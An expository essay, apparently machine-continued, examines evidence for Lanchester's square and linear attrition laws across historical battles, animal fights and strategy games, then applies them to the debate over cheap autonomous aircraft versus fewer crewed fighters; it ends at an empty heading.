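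Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, used three statistical methods to test the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The data did not fit a square law with a single set of coefficients. They also tried dividing the campaign into three periods with different coefficients. One reviewer, Stymfal, reports that the fit was still inadequate, while another, Das, reports that the square law did poorly unless the campaign was divided. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the square law was neither proved nor disproved as a general description of attrition.

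These fits fail partly because they don't predict the pace of the fighting. A daily fit with constant coefficients assumes that the same number of soldiers does the same damage every day, but armies rest, regroup and wait for ammunition. If a lull halves both sides' losses, the daily fit gets worse, even though the exchange ratio may match the square law exactly. Poor daily fits are therefore strong evidence against using the equations to predict when losses will occur, but much weaker evidence about the trade-off between numbers and quality.

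The most recent refits reuse the same battles. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) revised the square law using the principle of least action from physics, then forecast each day's strength at Kursk and Iwo Jima from the days before. The revised model's errors stayed below 4%. For the German army at Kursk they stayed below 0.5%, whereas the square law was wrong by more than 7% on some early days. For both armies at Kursk, the square law predicted daily losses less accurately than assuming the average loss every day.

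However, the new model leaves out the part of Lanchester's theory that matters here, the effect of the enemy's size. In its simplest form, it forecasts that an army will lose the same share of its strength tomorrow as it lost today, so an army that has fallen from 1,000 to 980 will fall to about 960. This may well be a good way to forecast tomorrow's strength, but a commander could not use it to predict what would happen if the enemy were twice as large.

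Das has updated the 2019 paper with references up to 2026. The update again uses the Kursk records, separates tanks from artillery, and estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed losses most probable. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* adds chance to the square law and calculates the odds of winning for an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one. It finds that the odds depend mainly on relative effectiveness and on how many losses each side will tolerate. All this work offers new methods, but it adds no data from a new battle for measuring the exponent.

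### Air combat

Lanchester expected aircraft to follow the square law. Horwood, MacKay and Price, in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested this with data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam. They concluded that air combat does not follow the square law, and found that numbers helped the attackers more than the defenders.

During the Battle of Britain in 1940, Air Vice-Marshal Leigh-Mallory wanted to gather several squadrons into a "Big Wing" before attacking German bombers. Air Vice-Marshal Park, whose group defended south-east England, usually sent in one or two squadrons at a time. If the square law held, Leigh-Mallory's larger formations should have shot down more aircraft for each fighter lost.

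Horwood and colleagues compared daily sorties with daily losses in the battle. Their best estimate of the numbers exponent was 0.8 for the Royal Air Force and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe. Doubling the German numbers therefore multiplied German strength by about 2.5, while doubling the British numbers multiplied British strength by only about 1.7. Under the square law, both factors would have been 4. The force ratio explained less than 5% of the variation in the exchange ratio. In the Pacific from 1942 to 1945, the exponents were 1.3 for the Americans, who were mostly attacking, and 0.9 for the Japanese.

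Daily totals probably make the gap between the two sides' exponents look too small. Suppose a busy day has twice as many identical dogfights as a quiet one. Both sides then fly twice as many sorties and suffer twice the losses, whatever law governs each dogfight. Adding up many fights therefore pushes the two exponents towards each other, so Horwood and colleagues think the true gap is wider than 0.5. Totals also add random variation, which makes it harder to tell the linear law from the square law.

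The data from Vietnam are better. They give each side's aircraft numbers and losses in individual encounters from January 1965 to July 1967. American losses did not depend significantly on the number of aircraft on either side. When North Vietnamese fighters met American F-4 fighters, North Vietnamese losses rose in proportion to the numbers on both sides. Against F-105 fighter-bombers, North Vietnamese losses rose mildly, and only with the number of North Vietnamese fighters.

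Taken literally, the F-4 result means that doubling the number of F-4s doubled North Vietnamese losses and left American losses unchanged, which is an exponent of 2. Doubling the number of North Vietnamese fighters doubled their own losses and did not increase American losses, which is an exponent of 0. On this reading, the Americans should have flown in large formations and the North Vietnamese in small ones.

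These extreme values warrant some caution because most encounters involved fewer than ten aircraft on each side, many had no losses, and the regressions explained only a small part of the variation. A small effect could go undetected in such data.

Belief in the advantage of larger numbers had been influential in the US Air Force. Colonel John Warden, who designed the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, argued that losses rise disproportionately for an outnumbered side. He relied on a 1970 analysis of monthly data from Korea and of 12 campaigns in the Second World War. Horwood and colleagues found no support for his claim in the Korean data. The Second World War campaigns do support it, but each provides only one data point. The campaigns also differed in aircraft and pilots, so a side with more aircraft may also have had better ones.

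Commander Nigel Ward, who led a squadron of British Sea Harriers in the Falklands War of 1982, drew on training exercises to explain why numbers would help a defender so little. Two fighters among 10 or 15 opponents can easily keep track of each other and treat every other aircraft as a target. Pilots in the larger group have to work out which aircraft are friendly before they can shoot. This resembles the earlier case in which only a few attackers can reach each target, except that confusion rather than lack of space keeps the others from firing.

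A large defensive formation also takes time to assemble. The Big Wings often arrived after the bombs had been dropped, and were visible to the German escorts as they approached. Park's squadrons arrived sooner and were harder for the Germans to catch.

A defender can succeed without destroying many aircraft. Argentine pilots often dropped their bombs and turned for home when they detected just two Harriers, but the attrition equations do not capture this British success. The exponents therefore measure only part of the effect of numbers in air defence. More patrols might have turned back more raids without shooting down more aircraft, as Ward argued when he complained that too few Harriers were patrolling at low level.

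Large numbers still win air wars over months and years. In the first half of 1944, the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft over Germany by day and lost 2,010. It was heavily outnumbered, so the nearly equal losses seem to fit the linear law better than the square law, though many of the Allied losses were bombers. But the Americans could replace their aircraft and crews. Their effective combat sorties in Europe rose from about 50,000 in 1943 to about 560,000 in 1944, while Germany was fighting on several fronts and running out of pilots and fuel. Even under the linear law, a side that can sustain equal losses for longer will win.

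### How a square-law battle can give the wrong exponent

D. S. Hartley's exponent of 0.7 comes from p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, so doubling the enemy's numbers raises an army's losses by 37%, while doubling its own numbers raises them by 68%. These figures may not show cause and effect, because several features of historical data could produce a low exponent even if every battle followed the square law. If they did show cause and effect, generals would have been wrong for centuries to concentrate their troops.

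Generals choose when to fight, and the commander of a small army will often avoid battle unless better troops, better weapons or a strong position make up for the numbers. In Lanchester's example, 500 men with magazine rifles fight 1,000 men with single-shot rifles on equal terms under the square law. An analyst who assumed equal quality would see the larger army losing twice as many men and calculate an exponent of 0.

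Horwood and colleagues describe a similar error, in which battles are compared as if effectiveness were constant when it changes along with army size. Robert Helmbold called this the "constant fallacy". Adding more battles to the comparison does not remove the error if smaller armies are regularly better, or better placed, than the larger armies they agree to fight.

Counting troops who take no part in the fighting causes another error. Historians usually know how many men an army had on its rolls, but not how many fought. Osipov showed that this makes little difference if both armies engage the same share of their men. But a large army may have trouble getting everyone into action.

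Suppose that 1,000 men face 800 equally good ones, but a quarter of the 1,000 never fire. By Osipov's calculation, when the smaller army has lost 160 men, the larger has lost 171, instead of the 128 it would have lost if everyone had fired. An analyst who counted all 1,000 would get an exponent of about 0.7, the same as Hartley's, even though the battle followed the square law. A quarter of one side not firing is therefore enough to produce Hartley's figure, though nobody has shown that this is where it comes from.

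The lower exponent may be more useful to a commander deciding how many troops to send. If a quarter of every large army will stand idle, the exponent for the troops sent is lower than the exponent for the troops who fight. The lower exponent is appropriate only if the army's size causes the idleness and it would happen again.

The laws are hard to tell apart when one side retreats early. If 1,000 men fight 800 equally good ones to the finish, they lose 400 under the square law and 800 under the linear law. But if the 800 give up after losing 160 men, the 20% that Osipov considered typical, the 1,000 lose 123 under the square law, 141 with an exponent of 3/2 and 160 under the linear law. A historian would have to detect a difference of 37 men in 1,000, after allowing for terrain, weapons and leadership. In Osipov's own data, the typical error for a single battle was more than half the larger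 army's losses.

Pooling many small fights into one large battle also affects Hartley's two powers. If a large battle is a collection of separate fights, doubling both armies doubles the number of fights and roughly doubles the losses, so p and q add up to about 1, whichever law governs the separate fights. Hartley's values add up to 1.2. The numbers exponent depends on the difference between p and q, which is harder to estimate because opposing armies tend to be of similar size, so their numbers rise together.

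Some errors push the exponent up. Larger armies often belong to richer states with more artillery and better supplies, which would make numbers look more valuable than they are. Encirclement has the same effect in Osipov's data. On balance, the errors in land battles seem more likely to lower the exponent, since attackers usually outnumber defenders and defenders usually have cover, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence from land battles is compatible with an exponent anywhere from below 1 to about 2.

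### What the equations leave out

Joshua Epstein objected that Lanchester's equations ignore withdrawal and the diminishing returns from crowding in more attackers. He also objected that they do not let a defender trade space for time, giving up ground to lose men more slowly.

If a retreat slows both sides' losses by the same factor, it mainly affects how long the campaign lasts and where it stops, and the exchange ratio stays the same. Under the square law, an army of 1,000 still has 877 men when an equally good army of 800 has fallen to 640, whether this takes a day or a month. But a retreat usually also changes how effective each side is. The pursuers have to leave their cover and advance into positions that the defenders have prepared, so the defenders may become several times as effective each time they fall back. Constant coefficients cannot describe this, and if it happens often,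 one would expect poor fits like those for the Ardennes and Kursk.

Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the square law, because they lower the exponent itself. Osipov made much the same point about long fronts in 1915, and his figures are some of the best evidence for it. They give an exponent of about 2 for the smaller armies and 1.4 for the largest. The Vietnamese and British air defenders seem to have reached the point where extra aircraft added little. An analyst who applies the square law to a very large force should therefore explain how all its units will get into action.

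Defenders of the equations often reply that the equations are aids to thought, not forecasts. Horwood and colleagues say that nobody can predict a war by calculating from the numbers on each side, but that a simple model is useful because it makes people think carefully about the parts of combat they can count. They worry more about complicated models, in which nobody can see the assumptions any longer, such as procurement software that the British Ministry of Defence advertised as having millions of variables and constraints.

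This reply is reasonable, but it justifies only modest uses of the equations. Anyone who uses the square law to decide how many ships or drones to buy is making a forecast and needs evidence for the exponent.

The dispute over the Big Wings shows how the equations can help even where the square law fails. At a meeting in October 1940, the Air Ministry agreed, probably correctly, that the more the British outnumbered the enemy, the more aircraft they would shoot down. But Fighter Command was short of pilots and needed to know whether larger formations would shoot down more aircraft for each fighter lost. By Lanchester's reasoning, they would do so only if the exchange ratio improved with the force ratio, and there is almost no sign of this in the daily records.

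## Tests with ants, chimpanzees and computer games

Insect fights and computer games avoid many of the problems that make historical battles hard to interpret. An experimenter can pit 40 termites against 10 in a dish, choose fighters by species or body size, and count the dead. In a game, the rules fix how much damage each unit does and how much it can take.

Ants are also more willing than most animals to fight to the death. In *Ant warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham explain that most animals gain nothing by risking their lives for a cause they have no direct stake in. Worker ants are sterile, so their evolutionary future depends on the colony.

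### Army ants and slave-makers

The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge applied Lanchester's laws to ants in 1993. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* quotes their argument that two kinds of ants have evolved strategies to suit the two laws. Army ants concentrate their attack on each nest as soon as they find it. Slave-making ants, which raid the nests of other species, are outnumbered by the defenders. Many have evolved "propaganda substances", chemicals that break the battle up into duels.

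Suppose 100 raiders attack a nest of 300 defenders, and each raider is four times as effective as a defender. Under the square law, all the raiders die and about 224 defenders survive. If they fight one-on-one instead, the raiders win with about 25 left.

Other biologists used the square law to explain why leaf-cutting ants send small workers rather than large soldiers to territorial battles, and why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their non-invasive relatives. These explanations are plausible, but biologists already knew about the behaviour they explain. In *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) said they knew of no study that had checked the laws against the number of deaths in animal fights.

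Some ant colonies combine fighters that take few resources to produce with others that take many. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes ants whose smallest workers fight in the front line. The larger workers are much scarcer and far more lethal, and some weigh 500 times as much as a small one. The small workers' deaths keep losses among the large ones low. Like the decoys in a mixed force, the small workers draw attacks away from the fighters that do most of the killing, but they can also injure the enemy.

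### Why strength counts for more in close combat

A strong ant is probably better both at killing and at defending itself, whereas a rifle helps a soldier kill but does not stop bullets. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons argued that numbers should therefore matter less in animal fights, relative to individual ability, than the square law predicts. They expected two other features of close combat to have the same effect. First, a group's own size affects how often its members meet an enemy, much as it affects losses under area fire. Second, when ants crowd around one opponent, the third and later attackers may add less than the second.

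They wrote a group's fighting strength as

a^λ A^x,

where a is now the fighting ability of one animal and x is the numbers exponent. If λ is 1, ability helps only in attack, as in Lanchester's equations. If λ is 2, it helps equally in attack and defence, like the earlier unit with twice the firepower and twice the toughness. A group that faces N times its own numbers needs N^(x/λ) times the enemy's ability.

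To represent crowding, they let the rate of killing level off as more attackers surround each opponent. *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals*, a set of lecture notes, prefers this version to one in which the rate keeps rising ever more slowly, because the returns probably have an upper limit. Suppose a group reaches half its maximum rate of killing when it outnumbers the enemy H to one. If λ is 1, the outnumbered side needs

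N(1 + HN)/(N + H)

times the enemy's ability. When N is very large, this is close to HN, so doubling the enemy's numbers only doubles the ability needed. If λ is 2, the answer is the square root of the same formula.

The table shows how many times the enemy's ability a group needs to match four times its own numbers.

| Model | Ability helps only in attack | Ability helps equally in attack and defence |
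|---|---|---|
| Square law | 16 | 4 |
| Crowding, with H = 3 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Linear law | 4 | 2 |

An ant with twice the ability of another could therefore be worth anywhere from 1.4 to four weaker ants, and researchers have to count deaths to find out the actual number.

### Measuring the exponent

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed a way to do it. An experimenter takes ants of one size from each of two colonies and makes them fight in several different ratios. The ants' quality is the same in every fight, so with the correct exponent the quantity

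(A₀^x − A^x)/(B₀^x − B^x)

should stay the same apart from chance, whatever the starting numbers. Here A and B are the survivors on each side. The experimenter tries different values of x and keeps the one that makes this quantity most nearly constant.

Experiments must vary the ratio of the two sides' numbers to tell the laws apart. In *Discovering Native Ant Species*, researchers made red imported fire ants fight equal numbers of native ants. When 10 fire ants met 10 *Iridomyrmex anceps*, about 15% of the fire ants and nearly 75% of the native ants died within 36 hours. A fire ant was therefore about 3.4 times as effective as a native ant under the square law, and five times as effective under the linear law. Both laws fit the result perfectly because the equal starting numbers cancel out.

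In 2005, Plowes and Adams published a test using fire ants in varying ratios. A group's fighting strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, which did not fit the square law. Outnumbering the enemy therefore did little to improve the exchange ratio.

In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis, Jockusch and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with termites from Costa Rica. They used workers, which bite, because the soldiers spray a sticky substance that works better against ants and vertebrates than against other termites. They painted the termites to mark their colony and put them in small dishes in ratios of 40 to 10, 25 to 25 and 10 to 40. Three pairs of colonies fought three times at each ratio, for a total of 27 battles. In control dishes without enemies, no more than two termites died in 12 hours, so nearly all the deaths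 in the battles came from fighting.

The laws predict clearly different losses at four to one. If 40 termites fight 10 equally good ones to the finish, the larger group loses between one and two under the square law, between three and four with an exponent of 3/2, and 10 under the linear law. Clifton and colleagues found that the larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts.

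They also filmed the battles, and the films did not support Lanchester's explanation for the advantage. In the equations, each unit destroys enemies at the same rate however many comrades it has, but the termites killed more effectively when they had nestmates nearby. This is like MacKay's exception for ten men who achieve more together than separately, and it makes the result harder to apply to larger battles. If a termite benefits only from the few nestmates it can touch, the benefit may stop growing once every termite has enough nestmates within reach. An exponent measured with 50 termites might then be too high for 5,000.

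### Chimpanzees and other mammals

Researchers can't stage fights to the death between chimpanzees, so they play them recorded calls and watch how they respond. Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002), in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, found that a model derived from the square law predicted when wild chimpanzees were willing to enter a contest with another group. The model also predicted that when each side has several individuals, these chimpanzees should enter only if they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to one.

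Outnumbering an opponent three to two is still dangerous. If all the fighters are equally good and fight to the finish, the larger side wins about 78% of the time when it can concentrate its attacks, and about 69% of the time in duels. Because this difference is small and the experiments measure the decision to approach rather than losses in a fight, they provide little evidence about the exponent. Under either law, chimpanzees should become more willing to fight as their numbers increase, and the point at which they decide to approach depends on what they expect to gain by winning and what they risk by losing.

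Records of fights between wild animals support an advantage for numbers, but they mostly show only which side won. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analyzed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male had the strongest influence on which group won. The researchers suggest that old males help because they have much more experience of fighting. Lanchester's basic equations treat all units on a side as identical, so they cannot represent the effect of one experienced individual.

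*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviewed quantitative studies of conflicts between animal groups and found that the larger group usually wins. One of the few exceptions is the vervet monkey. Larger groups of vervets are more spread out, and spread-out groups are less likely to win, probably because they have trouble coordinating. If so, they resemble a large army that cannot get all its men into action.

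### StarCraft

StarCraft is a computer game in which players build armies and fight each other in real time. Programs that play it need a quick way to decide whether to attack or retreat. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, used the equations

dA/dt = −bA^(2−x)B and dB/dt = −aB^(2−x)A,

which make x the numbers exponent. They started by scoring each unit as its damage per frame times its hit points, which is firepower times toughness, and gave a mixed army the average score of its units. They then adjusted the scores to fit past battles.

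The best single exponent was about 1.56 in SparCraft, a simulator that does not model collisions between units. Units that never block each other can crowd around a target more easily than in the real game, so the simulator may exaggerate the advantage of having more units.

Stanescu and colleagues tested the equations on 500 simulated battles between mixed armies. The equations predicted 89.8% of the winners after training on only 10 battles, and 93.2% after training on 500. An earlier model, which scored ten marines as exactly ten times one marine, predicted 83.0% and 91.2% on a somewhat easier set of battles.

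They also put the equations into UAlbertaBot, a program that builds only one kind of close-combat unit, and had it play 200 games against each of six other programs. The table shows how often it won.

| How the program decided whether to attack | Average games won | Games won against MooseBot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating each battle | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Equations with standard unit scores | 63.9% | 69.0% |
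| Equations with scores learned for each opponent | 69.7% | 93.0% |

The first improvement is small enough to be luck. The second is too large to be luck, but about 70% of it comes from games against MooseBot. The equations were at least as good as simulation for this purpose, and much faster.

Uriarte and Ontañón (2016), in *Combat Models for RTS Games*, used games between professional players instead of simulated battles. They selected 6,066 fights in which one army was wiped out, with an average of about nine units per fight, and compared several ways of predicting the winner from the units' published statistics:

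| Method | Winners predicted |
|---|---|
| Add up damage times hit points for every unit | 90.4% |
| Add up damage times the square root of hit points | 92.1% |
| Compare how long each army would take to destroy the other at its starting firepower | 93.6% |
| Square law | 94.1% |

The first method is the linear law, because doubling an army doubles its score. The third is nearly the square law. It multiplies an army's total firepower by its total hit points, and both double when the army's numbers double, so the score quadruples. When every unit can attack every other, the third method picks the same winner as the square law. Changing from the linear law to the square law corrects three to four predictions in every hundred. Both laws predict well, probably because one side was clearly stronger in most of these fights. A high rate of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence for any particular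 exponent.

A player also needs more than a prediction of the winner. Uriarte and Ontañón used three of their models to plan a program's moves against StarCraft's built-in opponent, playing 100 games with each model. The program won 68 games with the square law, 75 with a model that removed one casualty at a time, and 60 with the third method in the table. A hand-written strategy won 98.

Games can show that Lanchester's mathematics works when its conditions are met. A StarCraft unit has a fixed number of hit points, does a known amount of damage, and never panics or tires. The result is still informative because the programmers wrote rules only for individual units, and the exponent for armies emerges from the battles. The simulated battles suggest that range and movement alone can bring that exponent below 2.

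But games cannot show that soldiers or drones meet the same conditions, and most StarCraft fights do not meet them either. Uriarte and Ontañón identified about 140,000 fights in 600 games. Fewer than a tenth ended with an army destroyed, and the accuracy figures cover only those fights. Far more ended because reinforcements arrived or the shooting stopped.

### Open ground and barriers

The equations for StarCraft ignore terrain, but Franks and Partridge had predicted that open ground would favour large numbers and obstacles would favour strong fighters. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* by changing the battlefield and keeping the fighters the same.

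Lymbery and colleagues began with the game Age of Empires II, in which they set nine strong infantry units, called Teutonic Knights, against increasing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. The knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen on open ground, and up to 70 when barriers of water funnelled the swordsmen towards them. They point out that nobody had programmed Lanchester's laws into the game.

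These results can be turned into a rough comparison of exponents. The knights' quality was the same in both places, so

(50/9)^x on open ground = (70/9)^y among the barriers,

where x and y are the two exponents. This makes x about 1.2 times y. If the exponent was 2 on open ground, for example, it was about 1.67 among the barriers.

Another possible explanation is that the limit on attackers per target applied in both places, since swordsmen have to stand next to a knight to hit him. The linear law would then hold in both, and the barriers would have reduced the number of swordsmen who could reach each knight at once by about 29%. Two break-even numbers are not enough to decide between these explanations. Finding the exponent directly would require repeating the experiment with different numbers of knights to see whether the break-even ratio changes with the size of the battle, since it must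 stay the same if the exponent is fixed.

Lymbery and colleagues then tested real ants. The strong fighters were Australian meat ants, which always beat the much smaller Argentine ants one-on-one. Twenty meat ants fought increasing numbers of Argentine ants, up to 200. They fought some battles in bare plastic containers and others in the same containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips.

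This is what the theory predicts, but deaths on one side alone are not enough to estimate an exponent. The strips could also have reduced deaths by keeping the ants apart and slowing the battle. If they did only that, both species would have lost fewer ants, and the exchange ratio would have stayed the same.

*Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes a related experiment with fire ants, whose workers vary greatly in size. The researchers gave competing colonies the same total weight of ants, divided into many small workers or fewer large ones. This is similar to spending a fixed budget on numbers or quality. Colonies with large workers lost more of them in open arenas than in tunnels, as the theory predicts. The type of arena made no significant difference for colonies with small workers, although one would expect them to do better in the open.

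Invasive ants tend to be small and to live in very large colonies, and they do especially well on disturbed land, where people have often cleared away undergrowth and debris. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that putting natural debris back could help larger native ants hold their ground. The debris would do this by limiting how many ants can fight at once. The researchers acknowledge that invasive ants may do well on disturbed land for many other reasons, so the idea needs a trial outdoors.

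## Cheap autonomous weapons against fewer, better ones

A fire-ant colony can turn the same amount of food into many small workers or fewer large ones, and air forces face a similar choice with money. For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very good aircraft. In a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is shifting the balance towards quantity. Their argument uses Lanchester's square law, but another of the four competitions, hiding against finding, affects whether that law applies.

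### Why AI might favour numbers

An aircraft without a pilot is cheaper in several ways, according to an account of the report in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. It needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, so it is also lighter. It requires no pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile, testing it occasionally. Commanders can also accept heavier losses because no pilot is on board.

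The savings affect Lanchester's equations by increasing the number of aircraft that a given budget buys, not by making each aircraft a better fighter.

Crewed fighters have become so expensive that the United States buys far fewer of them. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that the next one would cost $300 million. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* reports that the Pentagon planned to buy 86 crewed fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72% fewer than it bought in 1985. If a whole fleet shrank by 72%, each remaining aircraft would have to be about 13 times as effective to preserve the fleet's strength under the square law, or 3.6 times under the linear law.

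The alternative is usually called "affordable mass". *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) traces the term to a 2021 idea about munitions. The Air Force adopted it in 2023 for cheaper, semi-autonomous aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters. The RAND calculation goes further by pitting the cheap aircraft alone against the expensive ones.

### The Me 262 and the Mustang

How many cheap aircraft are enough depends on how much better an expensive one could be. Burdette and colleagues use the example of the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which fought American propeller-driven P-51D Mustangs at the end of the Second World War. ScienceBlog gives the jet's advantage in lethality as roughly 9 to 1. Under the square law, it would therefore take √9 = 3 Mustangs to match each jet. The RAND researchers suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage either side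 could have over a sophisticated opponent.

Nobody can read such an advantage directly from a list of losses. If A is the number of jets and B the number of Mustangs, the rate equations for aimed fire give

a/b = (Mustangs lost per jet lost) × (B/A).

An analyst who assumes the square law therefore multiplies the exchange ratio by the force ratio to get the effectiveness ratio. Under the linear law, the exchange ratio is the effectiveness ratio. The table shows three hypothetical records that all produce a 9 to 1 advantage under the square law.

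| Mustangs per jet | Mustangs lost per jet lost | Jet's effectiveness under the square law | Jet's effectiveness under the linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

In the last row, both sides lose the same number of aircraft. Under the square law, the jet is nine times as effective as a Mustang, because it achieved equal losses while outnumbered nine to one. Under the linear law, it is no better than a Mustang. The break-even number is three Mustangs per jet in every row under the square law, but nine, three and one in successive rows under the linear law.

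The calculation is harder for real air battles because the exchange ratio depends on which losses are counted. Pumpkin (2025), a contributor to an online firearms forum, quotes figures for 18 March 1945, when 37 Me 262s attacked 1,221 bombers escorted by 632 fighters and shot down 12 bombers and one fighter. The comparison is with the Mustang, a fighter, but including the bombers makes the jets' exchange ratio 13 times as high as counting only the fighter.

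The force ratio is just as uncertain. There were 17 escorts for each jet that day. If all the escorts had been fighting, and the jets had lost two of their own for each escort they destroyed, the square law would still make each jet 8.5 times as effective as an escort. Most of the escorts were probably nowhere near the jets, so an analyst who counted them all would greatly exaggerate the jets' quality.

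Allied pilots also attacked Me 262s on the ground and during take-off and landing, when the jets' speed did not protect them. Including these losses lowers the jet's calculated advantage. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of dogfights, but a planner choosing which aircraft to buy needs to count them.

One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on quality. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which American fighters have a 27 to 1 advantage over Chinese ones and larger numbers still overcome it. If 27 is the effectiveness ratio, China would break even with 5.2 aircraft for each American fighter. If it improved its aircraft enough to reduce the ratio to nine, it would need only three. The example supports the article's point that the larger side doesn't have to match its opponent's quality,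 but the 27 to 1 figure also suggests that RAND's analysts have not always regarded nine as the limit.

### 300 aircraft against 950

The RAND example sets 300 aircraft with a 9 to 1 advantage against 950 cheaper ones. The fighting strengths under the square law are

9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500.

The larger force wins and has √92,500, or about 304, aircraft left. It loses 646 to destroy 300.

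ScienceBlog describes each of the better aircraft as killing nine for every one lost, which confuses effectiveness with the exchange ratio. The cheaper side loses about 2.8 aircraft for each enemy it destroys at the start of this battle, and about 2.2 over the whole battle. If the better aircraft destroyed nine for each one lost throughout, they would win, losing about 106 while destroying all 950, and 194 would remain. This is the result under the linear law, which would require the cheaper side to have 2,700 aircraft to break even.

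The larger force also wins only narrowly, with 50 aircraft more than the break-even number of 900. With chance included, Kearney and Martin's approximation gives the 300 about a 7% chance of winning. For the larger force to win, the exponent on numbers must also be at least 1.91, since 950/300 raised to that power is about 9. If the exponent were 1.5, the larger force would need about 1,300 aircraft. The exponents estimated from the Battle of Britain, 1.3 and 0.8, are well below 1.91.

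### What the same money buys

A better argument for quantity takes cost into account. ScienceBlog reports that a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20, so the same budget would buy 4.7 times as many. Under the square law, that numerical advantage would offset a J-20 that was about 22 times (4.7²) as effective as each drone, but under the linear law it would offset one only 4.7 times as effective.

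At this price, the 950 cheap aircraft cost as much as 202 crewed fighters, so the larger force is about a third cheaper than the 300 it defeats. It loses 646 aircraft, more than twice as many as the enemy, but these cost only as much as 137 crewed fighters, less than half the cost of the enemy's losses. It also loses no pilots. An air force with cheap crewed aircraft could in theory win the same battle, but it would need pilots for 950 aircraft and would have to expect to lose most of them.

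The next table keeps the 9 to 1 advantage and shows how many cheap aircraft would match 300 crewed ones. It also gives their cost as a share of the crewed force's cost.

| Numbers exponent | Cheap aircraft needed | Cost compared with the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| 1.5 | about 1,300 | 92% |
| 1.3 | about 1,630 | 115% |
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |
| 0.8 | about 4,680 | 332% |

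The cheap force is the better buy if the exponent is above about 1.42, which is much lower than the 1.91 needed in the battle of 300 against 950. But 1.42 is in the middle of the range that the historical evidence leaves open, so the evidence doesn't settle which force is the better buy.

The table combines a quality ratio from two aircraft of 1945 with a price ratio from two modern ones. No air battle has shown whether a J-20 is three times as effective as a robotic fighter or 30 times. With equal budgets, the J-20s would win under either law if they were 30 times as effective, and lose under either if they were three times as effective. The two laws predict different winners only if the quality ratio is between 4.7 and 22.

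The price ratio is uncertain too. Novelly (2026) reports in *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* that the US Air Force wants a new drone with a $10 million airframe, plus the cost of sensors and other systems. ScienceBlog puts the price of a crewed F-35 at about $80 million. On the airframe price alone, one F-35 costs as much as eight drones, and under the square law an eight-to-one advantage in numbers would offset a 64-to-one disadvantage in effectiveness per aircraft. If sensors and other systems added $10 million per drone, the price ratio would fall to four and the offset to 16. Adding equipment to a cheap aircraft can therefore quickly weaken the case for it, and Burdette and colleagues warn the Pentagon against the temptation to do so. The calculation does not forecast a battle between the two aircraft, since the drone is meant to replace the Reaper, which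 is not a fighter.

Storage could instead raise the ratio. Suppose a crewed fighter costs as much to operate over its life as to buy, while storing and testing a robotic one adds 20% to its price. The ratio then rises from 4.7 to about 7.8, and the square-law offset from 22 to about 61.

### Range, bases and ammunition

The square law assumes that every aircraft is in action at once, which is difficult to arrange with 950. If they arrive in two equal waves, the second after the first has been destroyed, the 300 better aircraft beat both and have about 200 left. The larger side loses even if only 52 of its aircraft arrive after the rest have been destroyed.

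A larger margin makes the plan much safer. The price of 300 crewed fighters buys 1,410 robotic ones, which would still win if they arrived in two equal waves but lose if they arrived in three. They may be unable to arrive all at once, because small aircraft often have short ranges and bases near the enemy have limited room. A force that relies on numbers therefore needs enough aircraft beyond the break-even number to win even when they arrive separately.

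According to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, China can field more combat aircraft than the US Air Force, with significantly longer-ranged missiles. Range can matter more than a modest lead in numbers, because it lets one side shoot before the other can reply. In the RAND example, the side with 300 aircraft would turn defeat into a narrow victory by destroying only 51 opposing aircraft before they could fire, or about one for every six of its own.

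The website recommends LongShot, a programme to develop uncrewed vehicles that other aircraft carry into the air and release to fire their own missiles. This could solve the range problem, but it somewhat weakens the argument for numbers, because an enemy who shoots down a carrying aircraft before it releases the vehicles destroys them all.

Limited ammunition favours the larger force. If each of the 300 better aircraft carries six missiles and half the missiles hit, they can destroy 900 opponents before reloading. This would leave 50 of the 950, or 510 of a force of 1,410, even if none of the 300 were shot down before firing. Lanchester's equations assume that neither side runs out of ammunition, so they underestimate the advantage of numbers against an opponent with few missiles.

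### Finding the target

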